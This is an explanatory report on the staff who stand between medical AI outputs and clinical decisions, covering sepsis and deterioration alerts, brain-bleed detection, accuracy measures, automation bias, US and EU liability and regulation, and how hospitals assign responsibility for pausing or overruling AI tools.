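# Intermediary roles between clinicians and medical AI: who is responsible, what the roles do and whether they help

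## What stands between an AI output and a clinical decision

An intermediary role in medical AI is any job that connects an AI tool's output with the clinicians who act on it. Examples include a nurse who checks computer-generated warnings before phoning a doctor, and an informatics specialist who sets up those warnings, tracks how often they are right and teaches colleagues to read them. These jobs exist because software now flags scans, predicts which patients will get worse and suggests diagnoses, while clinicians still decide on treatment.

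Decision-support tools, software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, are older than the current wave of AI. Early ones matched patients against if-then rules that experts wrote. Machine-learning tools instead derive patterns from large sets of patient data, which are hard to inspect. Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, reviewed 25 studies of clinicians who used machine-learning tools at work. Ten reported that clinicians did not properly understand the tools or their outputs. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, compares the change in clinicians' work to the spread of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots moved from flying by hand to supervising, and at first they made new kinds of error, such as missing warnings or trusting the machine too much.

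### The tools

Imaging detection and triage tools search a scan for a particular finding, such as bleeding inside the skull, and may move that scan up the radiologist's reading list. Risk prediction tools turn vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record into a risk score for an event such as cardiac arrest. Language-model advisers take a description of a case and write out possible diagnoses, reasons for and against them, and next steps.

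A flag or a risk score appears without anyone asking for it, so somebody has to receive it. A language-model adviser usually answers a physician's own question, which leaves little room for an intermediary. Some designs leave even less room. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an adviser that made suggestions during the consultation, while the physician was still gathering information.

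### From a risk score to the bedside

Clinical deterioration is an acute worsening that puts a patient at substantial short-term risk of death or serious harm. It affects about 2% of US hospital admissions, according to *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (2025). Several people handle a computer's warning of deterioration before it changes a patient's treatment.

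A nurse first examines the patient and enters the findings in the record. The software calculates its score only from the record, so a late entry makes the score out of date. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* makes this point about the Rothman Index, a score used at Yale New Haven Hospital that depends on nurses' assessments.

The tool then has to turn the score into an alert, a message it sends when the score crosses a set threshold. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a tool that pulls new data every 20 minutes and pages staff when a patient's risk is above the threshold. It then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours, to spare staff repeated pages and let new data accumulate. Such a pause can block an important alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction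 Model of Sepsis*, simulated an eight-hour pause on a model from Epic, the electronic-records company. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages organs. With the pause, the model was hardly better than chance at identifying patients who were about to develop sepsis, probably because a false alarm early in the stay blocks the alert that would have come just before the illness.

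Next, the message must reach a person. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) lists five routes: a pop-up that blocks the screen, a score on a display, a list of high-risk patients, a link to a ready-made set of orders, and a message to particular staff. At Yale, alerts go to the phones of a team of nurses with critical-care training. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) describes a Romanian hospital where alerts go to the ward nursing station. Staff can miss a score on a display, and a message to a whole nursing station may reach many people without making any one of them responsible for acting on it.

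After an alert, someone has to assess the patient. In a Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), 2,906 ward admissions triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of them. The hospital had made the review optional. Some of the other patients probably needed nothing, but the figure gives an idea of how often alerts can go without follow-up.

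Even when a score reaches the bedside, it may not lead to treatment. Ayorinde and colleagues cite users of a sepsis tool who could not tell whether a fall in the score from 25 to 20 meant the patient was improving. A physician who received a patient's predicted risk of dying within a year asked, "What do I do with this information?"

### From a flagged scan to treatment

Suppose a patient arrives in the emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. The scanner sends the images to the radiologist's queue and to the AI tool. If the tool detects bleeding, it either moves the scan up the queue or shows a notification, depending on its settings. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) summarises a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, which found that tools that reordered the queue cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for passive notifications.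 But when a reordering tool misses a bleed, other scans move ahead of that patient's, and the patient may wait longer than if the hospital had no AI.

The radiologist then reads the scan and may disagree with the flag. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Radiologists who distrust the tool this much will rarely repeat its mistakes, but they may also dismiss a correct flag.

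After the radiologist reads the scan, the result has to reach the treating team, which may need to call a neurosurgeon, arrange intensive care or reverse a blood thinner. The time AI saves varies widely between hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19, whereas the average saving for bleeds in Momin's review was 4.3 minutes. Neither figure includes the time taken to phone the treating team.

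### What the accuracy figures mean

A threshold is the score at which the tool sends an alert. Once a hospital has set it, every patient falls into one of four groups: true positives (an alert and the condition), false positives (an alert without the condition), false negatives (the condition without an alert) and true negatives (neither). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

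Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Lowering the threshold catches more real cases and produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place:

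Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is why the same tool can seem reliable in one department and a nuisance in another. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) reports bleeds in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. If the tool were equally sensitive and specific in both groups, a much larger share of its flags would be false in the minor-trauma group.

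Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, matters most to staff who answer alerts, and it is often low. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, at the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6% and positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

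Even that result overstates the tool's performance, because the usual method selects scores with hindsight, which a nurse on shift does not have. It counts only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it and from the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the predictions hour by hour, positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They tested the model in a single health system, before any tuning to local patients, and they cite better hour-by-hour results from elsewhere. A hospital therefore learns little from another hospital's figures until it has done local validation, which means testing the tool on its own patients before relying on it.

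### Automation bias, alert fatigue and drift

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group whose suggestions had no planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't separate the harm done by bad suggestions from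 the lost benefit of good ones.

Clinicians do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers of mammograms were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than from a colleague. Still, an intermediary who screens alerts is another reader, and the role itself does not protect them from automation bias.

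Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many unhelpful ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied warnings about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, and found that clinicians became more likely to override them with each additional alert. Overrides are an imperfect measure of fatigue, since some of these warnings concerned refills for patients who had already tolerated the drug. The number of alerts can also jump without any change to the tool. EHRIntelligence reported that when COVID-19 reached 24 hospitals in 2020, the daily share of patients who set off an alert from Epic's earlier sepsis model rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

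Drift is a change in a tool's accuracy over time as patients, equipment or practice change. A new laboratory instrument can shift the values that go into a model, and a new treatment guideline can change what those values imply for the patient. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated several years of use. The model's calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. The main problem is that this change is hard to see from the ward. Alerts keep arriving and look the same as before, but the threshold no longer corresponds to the level of risk the hospital intended.

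### The people in between

An alert reviewer examines the tool's output for individual patients and decides what to pass on. For example, the nurses who ran Duke's Sepsis Watch tool were its main users and told physicians about its results. They said the work required clinical judgment, critical-care experience and the confidence to speak to senior doctors they might never have met. They thought strong computer skills were unnecessary.

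A decision support specialist tests the tool, adjusts its settings, monitors its accuracy and trains its users. Technical skill does matter in this role, and the specialist may never see a patient. An AI coordinator does both kinds of work for one or more tools, and might follow up missed flags in the morning and review a month of false alarms in the afternoon.

Hospitals do not use these names consistently, so anyone comparing two hospitals has to ask what staff do as well as what they are called. According to *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, Kaiser Permanente in Northern California calls its alert reviewers "virtual quality nurse consultants". UMC Utrecht's *AI for Health* page describes a team that brings AI tools into safe clinical use, which is largely specialist work. But in *Huidige AI implementaties binnen de zorg*, Peters (2025) lists job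 titles for the team that include data scientist, information analyst and a quality and patient safety post.

### Two hypotheses about adding a person

The case for these roles rests on the hypothesis that some handovers are nobody's job and that a named person could make sure they happen. The job descriptions of nurses, radiologists and physicians seldom cover following up on an unanswered page, or noticing that alerts are right less often than they were last year. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) warns that without formal coordination, accountability for AI outputs may stay "diffuse or unassigned".

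*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital where the information systems administration counted a pop-up alert as a success if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. The definition did not include whether clinicians found the alert helpful or whether patients did better. Staff agreed that there were too many alerts, but the hospital changed or retired few of them. A decision support specialist with the authority to switch alerts off would clearly be useful there.

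The rival hypothesis is that another person adds delay and blurs responsibility. Delay is a serious objection where warnings are short. In the Boston data, when the sepsis model gave an alert before the illness, the median warning was two hours, and a review would use up part of that time. The reviewer's distance from the patient is another worry. *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* (2026) quotes a nurse who "just did the bare minimum" when covering colleagues' alerts for unfamiliar patients. Responsibility can blur when the ward assumes that the reviewer would have called and the reviewer assumes that the ward is already watching. Who is then legally liable is a separate question.

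A hospital could also change the tool instead of hiring someone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT, again with planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial used written cases, and ratings can't do bedside work, but a new post ought to do better than this cheaper option.

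If the main problem is handovers that nobody is responsible for, an intermediary should raise the share of justified alerts that lead to action and shorten the time to treatment. If the rival hypothesis is right, that time should lengthen, and staff should disagree about who was watching the patient. Both could hold in the same hospital, because intermediaries work at different points between the AI output and the decision. A reviewer who checks pages before they reach the ward can delay treatment, whereas a specialist who corrects a badly set alert threshold does not.

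## Who answers in law when an AI tool contributes to harm

In the United States, the clinician and the hospital are usually liable for harm to a patient, even when an AI tool contributed to it. Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, said this is true in most states. When something goes wrong, Anderson said, "Right now it's the health system."

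This result comes from the general rules on negligence, employers and defective products, not from a special body of AI law. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, said in its November 2024 report *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* that it expected courts to settle most of the question. Few courts have yet ruled on clinical AI, so much of what follows is reasoning from older cases about doctors, hospitals and devices.

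### One missed bleed, four routes

In a hypothetical case, a patient has a head CT after a fall, at a hospital where an AI tool reorders the radiologist's reading list. The tool misses a small bleed and moves other scans ahead, delaying the radiologist's reading by three hours. Seeing no flag, the radiologist reports the scan as normal. The emergency physician sends the patient home, the bleed grows, and the patient suffers lasting brain damage.

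**Malpractice** is negligence by a professional. The patient has to prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, that the reading fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist, that the poor reading caused the injury, and that the injury led to a loss. Other radiologists usually testify about the standard. The AI tool's failure to flag the bleed is a weak defence, because the radiologist's job was to read the images. A better defence is that the bleed was faint enough for competent colleagues to miss. Even if the reading was poor, the claim fails if surgery that evening would probably not have helped, because the patient can't then prove that the reading caused the injury.

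In a JAMA article, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II and colleagues reasoned that a physician who gives standard care is currently fairly safe from liability even if the AI correctly advised something else, but one who harms a patient by following the AI away from standard care is exposed. The legally safest use of AI is therefore to confirm what the physician would have done anyway, which gives up much of its possible benefit. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* lists the article's suggestions, including that physicians learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it. The standard of care can change, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that reasonable practice will come to include AI. The AMA has listed liability for not using AI, as well as for using it, among its priorities for state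 law.

**Claims against the hospital.** Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. If the radiologist is an employee, the hospital pays for the misreading even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the radiologist works for an outside teleradiology company, the hospital can argue that it is not the employer, and the patient can reply that the hospital presented the radiologist as one of its own.

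The hospital may also have been negligent in its own right. The patient's lawyer would ask whether anyone validated the tool locally before it began to reorder the queue, and whether the hospital set a maximum wait for unflagged scans. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, suggested to Law360 that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly. A decision support specialist's work matters most in this kind of claim, because test reports and monitoring records are the hospital's evidence that it took care. Those records can also hurt the hospital if they show that it knew of a problem and left the tool running.

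Under product liability law, the patient can claim that the tool's design was defective or that the developer gave inadequate warnings. A tool sold as catching 90% of bleeds will miss one in ten even when it works as described, so a single missed bleed is weak evidence of a defect. The patient needs evidence that the tool performed worse than the developer said, or that a safer design was available. Getting that evidence means obtaining the developer's data and paying experts to analyse it. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

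Developers have another defence in many states, the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets the maker of a drug or device meet its duty to warn patients by warning the treating physician. The "intermediary" here is that physician, not someone in one of the intermediary roles that hospitals create for AI.

Developers can often still be sued under state law over AI tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, has authorised. By May 2024 the FDA had authorised 882 AI devices, the great majority in radiology, according to the AMA's 2024 report. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. But most AI tools reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, and that route usually leaves such claims open.

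**Contract.** The hospital and the developer can agree in advance who bears the cost. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much a party has to pay. The patient can still sue the hospital, because the patient did not sign the contract. Suppose the hospital settles the missed-bleed case for $2 million, and the developer has promised to cover losses from faults in its software, up to one year's licence fee of $100,000. Even if the developer accepts that its software was at fault, the hospital must still pay $1.9 million.

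ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide to these contracts, notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially where they use one client's data to improve models for others. It advises the parties to address claims about algorithmic bias explicitly in the contract. A hospital also has to consider whether the vendor could pay, since an indemnity from a small company without insurance may be worth very little.

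Small changes in the facts change which claim is strongest:

| What happened | Strongest claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and the radiologist both miss the bleed | Malpractice by the radiologist | Competent radiologists could have missed it too |
| The tool flags the bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag | Malpractice, with the flag as evidence | The flags are often wrong, and the radiologist recorded a reason |
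| The tool flags the bleed and an alert reviewer closes the flag | Negligence by the reviewer, for which the hospital answers as employer | The reviewer followed a reasonable protocol |
| The tool flags the bleed but the message reaches nobody | Negligence by the hospital, or a defect in the software | Each blames the other's system |
| The tool has missed more bleeds since a scanner upgrade | Negligence by the hospital for not monitoring it | The developer gave no warning about upgrades |

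Only one row lists an intermediary as a possible defendant, but in the cases in the last two rows, a lawyer would quickly ask whether the hospital had a specialist and what that person was supposed to check.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered a wrongful death case about software that screened for heart abnormalities, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (SC-2022-0847). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

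Such a term can help a developer even against a patient who never saw the licence, because it is evidence of what the developer undertook to do. If the developer supplied a test result and the doctor undertook to decide what it meant, the developer can argue that the doctor made the fatal decision. Almost any developer of a decision-support tool can put the same term in its licence. However, the ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and the term is a weak defence against a claim that the software itself was defective. A court might also give the term less weight if the doctor had no practical way to check the output.

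Intermediary roles can conflict with these terms. A licence might require a physician to make every final decision, while the hospital lets a nurse close alerts that no physician sees. If a case is missed, the developer could argue that the hospital used the tool outside the agreed terms and refuse to pay under the indemnity. The hospital should settle with the developer whether the licence permits the role before anyone starts work in it.

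### Who wants the rules changed

The AMA wants to move liability away from physicians. In its 2026 liability framework, it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It argues that much of the development and deployment of AI is outside physicians' control, so they should not be expected to serve as the safeguard against patient harm from AI tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

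In November 2026 the AMA went further and adopted a policy that asks for legislation. Bettelheim reports its main demands:

- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular AI product would answer for harmful errors that result.

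These demands rest on the principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Lawyers have long used this principle in other fields because it gives the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost a reason to do so. It works well for one of the AMA's examples, in which an AI system makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to check what information the system used, but the developer and the hospital can test the data feed.

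Protecting physicians who use an AI tool as intended works less well when the tool fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist misses it too. The radiologist has the images on the screen and is better placed than anyone to see the blood. Yet one could argue that a radiologist who relied on the missing flag had used the tool as intended, so broad protection would cover the misreading. The patient would then have to bring the harder claim against the developer, and the radiologist would have less reason to look carefully. A legislature could avoid this by protecting physicians only from errors they had no reasonable way to detect.

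Other medical bodies have put more of the burden on physicians. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA complained to Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license physicians, would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Cohen was surprised by how much emphasis the principles placed on physicians. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said that physicians who use AI "should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The speaker also called for developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

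According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform. They argue that many systems are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. This is a fair point about a model's inner workings but less convincing about its results, because a hospital can compare alerts with what happened to its own patients, and the developer often can't see those records.

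AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is asking the FDA to keep its current methods of evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These positions on regulation also affect lawsuits. If developers collect little data on how their tools perform after sale, injured patients will find it harder to prove a defect, and hospitals will have less warning of one.

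The newest dispute is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Hospitals are also in an uncomfortable legal position, because it makes little sense to sue a clinician over a decision that the agent made for reasons the clinician can't find out.

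Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson sees this as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept part of the liability, particularly for semi-autonomous tools. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient can collect from the company, but it doesn't determine how a court would divide fault between the company and a clinician.

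Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If courts rule the same way in medical cases, the Alabama result may prove unusual. But Hilbert was speaking of AI in general, and in medicine, unlike most other uses, a licensed professional traditionally makes the final decision.

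### What mock jurors make of a disagreement with AI

Juries usually decide malpractice trials in the United States, so it matters how laypeople see a clinician who disagreed with an AI tool. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. US adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

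Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when told the tool's error rates, which suggests that a hospital should keep local figures for false alarms. A radiologist who can show that most flags in that department were wrong has a much better explanation for dismissing one.

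In an earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, published in the Journal of Nuclear Medicine in 2021, mock jurors read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave no similar protection. This fits poorly with Price and colleagues' reasoning that a physician who sticks to standard care should be safe. However, judges instruct juries in the law, and participants in an online experiment may simply be reporting whom they would blame.

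In both experiments, people individually judged short written cases without hearing opposing experts or deliberating. Most malpractice claims also end before trial. But lawyers settle based on what they think a jury would do, and a flag in the record is easy to explain to a jury. So is an alert that a reviewer closed, with the reviewer's name and the time beside it. For this reason, some clinicians would rather not see alerts at all.

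### Laws that call for competent or named people

Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred, but some regulations require an organisation to have suitable people in place beforehand. Two of these regulations come close to describing an intermediary role.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, and systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These organisations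 must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The Act does not prescribe a job title, and a hospital could give the task to its existing radiologists. But the overseer must have "authority", so a coordinator who can see that a tool is failing and needs a committee's approval to pause it would be a doubtful choice.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices. A hospital in the EU should check the current date for each tool before it plans a post to meet these duties.

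The American rule is narrower. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it covers decision-support tools, such as those that adjust a result for a patient's race. According to the AMA's 2024 report, physicians, hospitals and health systems must make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by algorithms and mitigate the harm. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed the new liability for physicians.

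The same rule requires organisations with 15 or more employees to name a Section 1557 coordinator. This person coordinates compliance with the whole civil-rights rule, including complaints, and needs no expertise in AI, so filling the post does not necessarily give a hospital an AI coordinator. Somebody has to list which tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. A decision support specialist can find that out faster than a compliance officer, so the specialist and the Section 1557 coordinator could usefully work together. As the rule dates from the previous administration, hospitals should confirm that its provisions on algorithms still apply.

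### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the worry behind many of these disputes. Elish argued that people tend to blame the human nearest to an automated system for its failures, even when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to.

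Lawton and colleagues applied a similar argument to medicine in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written mainly about the United Kingdom. A clinician who acts on AI advice remains responsible for the decision, and a claim against the developer is difficult. Liability therefore tends to fall on the clinician, even for faults the clinician did not cause.

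The evidence is fairly good that responsibility tends to fall on the people nearest the patient. Anderson's account of most states, the Alabama result and the medical boards' principles all support this. Whether those people lack control depends on the tool. The radiologist in the missed-bleed case could see all the data the AI used, so it is hard to call them a crumple zone. The term fits a nurse who reviews sepsis scores much better, because the nurse can't inspect the model that produces them and most of its alerts may be false, as they were in Boston. After a death, it is easy to find the one alert that mattered, even though it looked like all the others during the shift.

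An employed nurse or specialist will rarely pay damages personally, because the hospital or its insurer pays. But being blamed can still do them lasting harm. A licensing board can investigate them, the hospital can dismiss them, and insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a named practitioner to a national database that later employers consult.

Whether an intermediary reduces the treating clinician's legal risk depends mainly on what the clinician sees. If a reviewer closes a sepsis alert without telling the ward physician, nobody can fairly accuse the physician of ignoring it. The reviewer, and the hospital as employer, take on that part of the risk. If the reviewer passes the alert on, the physician faces as much risk as before, perhaps more, because a trained colleague has now said that the alert deserves attention. In the missed-bleed case, a reviewer removes almost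 none of the radiologist's risk, since the radiologist still has to read the scan.

Creating an intermediary role may give a hospital little legal protection. Under a long-standing rule of negligence law, someone who undertakes a service for another person's safety can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to offer it. A hospital that tells ward staff that a nurse reviews every alert gives them a reason to stop watching the scores themselves. If nobody reviews alerts after the nurse's shift ends, the hospital could be in a worse legal position than if it had promised nothing.

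One threshold badly chosen by a decision support specialist can affect hundreds of patients. None of them will have met the specialist, and their lawyers will probably sue the hospital. Inside the hospital, the specialist is still an obvious person to blame. How fair that is depends on the specialist's authority. A specialist who reported a fault but had no authority to switch the tool off did not control the outcome, and the hospital's records should show who did.

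## How hospitals divide responsibility among their own staff

A hospital that uses AI has to decide who chooses each tool, who checks it, who acts on its output and who stops it when it fails. Large hospitals usually divide these responsibilities among five levels: the board and senior executives, a chief AI officer, a committee drawn from several professions, an accountable owner for each tool, and the clinicians who use it. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for one tool inside the hospital. This internal division affects whether anyone notices a fault before a patient is hurt, while courts divide blame after an injury.

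### From the board to the bedside

The board decides how much risk the hospital will accept and how much it will spend. It rarely picks individual tools, though it can rule out a category, such as software that messages patients without a clinician's approval. One executive answers to the board for the whole programme. The AMA's governance toolkit starts with assigning this responsibility, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. Boards should also hear from the patient safety department, because the executive who bought the tools has a reason to report good news.

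*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the US surgical society SAGES, proposes a "Chief Health AI Officer" who vets new tools, monitors those in use and may phase out poor ones. Some hospitals give this work to the chief medical information officer, usually a physician who oversees electronic records. Either way, the same person often has to promote AI and police it, and an officer whose reputation depends on successful launches may be slow to withdraw a tool.

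A committee can counter that tendency if it has authority of its own. It approves a tool for a defined use, sets conditions such as local validation, and reviews the results. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found repeated recommendations to include data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patients. That range of expertise helps with approval, but a committee that meets monthly can't deal with urgent faults between meetings. It may also have a long queue of tools to review. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, up from 882 in May 2024.

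The accountable owner is typically a senior clinician in the department that uses the tool, such as the head of neuroradiology for software that detects brain bleeds. A decision support specialist runs the tests and the IT department maintains the connections, while the owner decides whether the results are good enough to keep using the tool. Choosing an owner is harder for a sepsis model that runs on every ward, because no single department looks after all those patients. Unless the hospital appoints someone, such as the physician who leads its sepsis programme, responsibility may fall to the IT department, which can check that the software is running but can't tell whether it helps patients.

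Frontline clinicians decide how to treat their own patients. Margaret Lozovatsky, chief medical information officer at the AMA, has said that "clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians". They can disregard a tool's output and report a fault, but they usually can't change a threshold or turn the tool off for everyone else. The SAGES paper suggests giving frontline clinicians support like that provided by clinical pharmacists, who monitor how a hospital's physicians use drugs. An alert reviewer works on the front line, whereas a decision support specialist mostly works for the accountable owner.

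Not all hospitals have these five levels. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study in NEJM AI based on interviews with 17 people at 13 US academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. Some centres had explicit procedures for reviewing predictive models, and others were adapting their existing procedures for decision support or electronic records. In a third group, one person decided which models to implement. This is quick and makes it clear who decided, but nobody checks that person's judgment, and the arrangement may collapse when they leave. Hospitals outside academic centres tend to have fewer specialist staff, so they may rely on one person more often.

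### Who may switch a tool off

A radiologist who ignores one flag leaves the tool running. The accountable owner can pause it for a whole department. The committee normally decides whether to withdraw it permanently, and an executive normally decides whether to end the contract. Hospitals often record who approves a tool but forget to record who can stop it.

It makes sense for pausing a tool to be easier than restarting it. The hospital could let the owner, the radiologist on duty or the decision support specialist pause a tool immediately, but let only the owner restart it, once someone has found the cause. Several people can share the power to pause because it does no harm if two of them use it. If they could all restart the tool, one person might turn it back on without knowing why a colleague stopped it.

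Pausing an AI tool can also hurt patients. If radiologists rely on the tool to move scans with suspected brain bleeds up the reading list, those scans will wait behind routine ones when it stops. Anyone with the power to pause it therefore needs a substitute that can start immediately, such as reading every emergency head CT before any other scan. It also helps to agree in advance on what should trigger a pause, because staff on a night shift may hesitate to stop an expensive system on their own judgment.

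Someone who has permission to pause a tool also needs the technical access to do it. An IT administrator may control that access, or the developer may if the software runs on its computers. A hospital can check whether the person is able to pause the tool by having them try it on a Sunday. The people who suffer from a bad tool can seldom stop it themselves. At the University of Michigan, nurses had to complain before the hospital paused its sepsis alerts.

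Hospitals also need a rule for overruling a tool in a single case, and a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania has a strict one. When someone reports possible neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20, and a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. For the highest scores, investigation is the default and only a supervisor can override it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a period when a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The rule makes it clear who overrode the tool, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. It would be a bad rule for a radiology reading room, because a radiologist who sees blood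 that the tool missed has to be able to act immediately.
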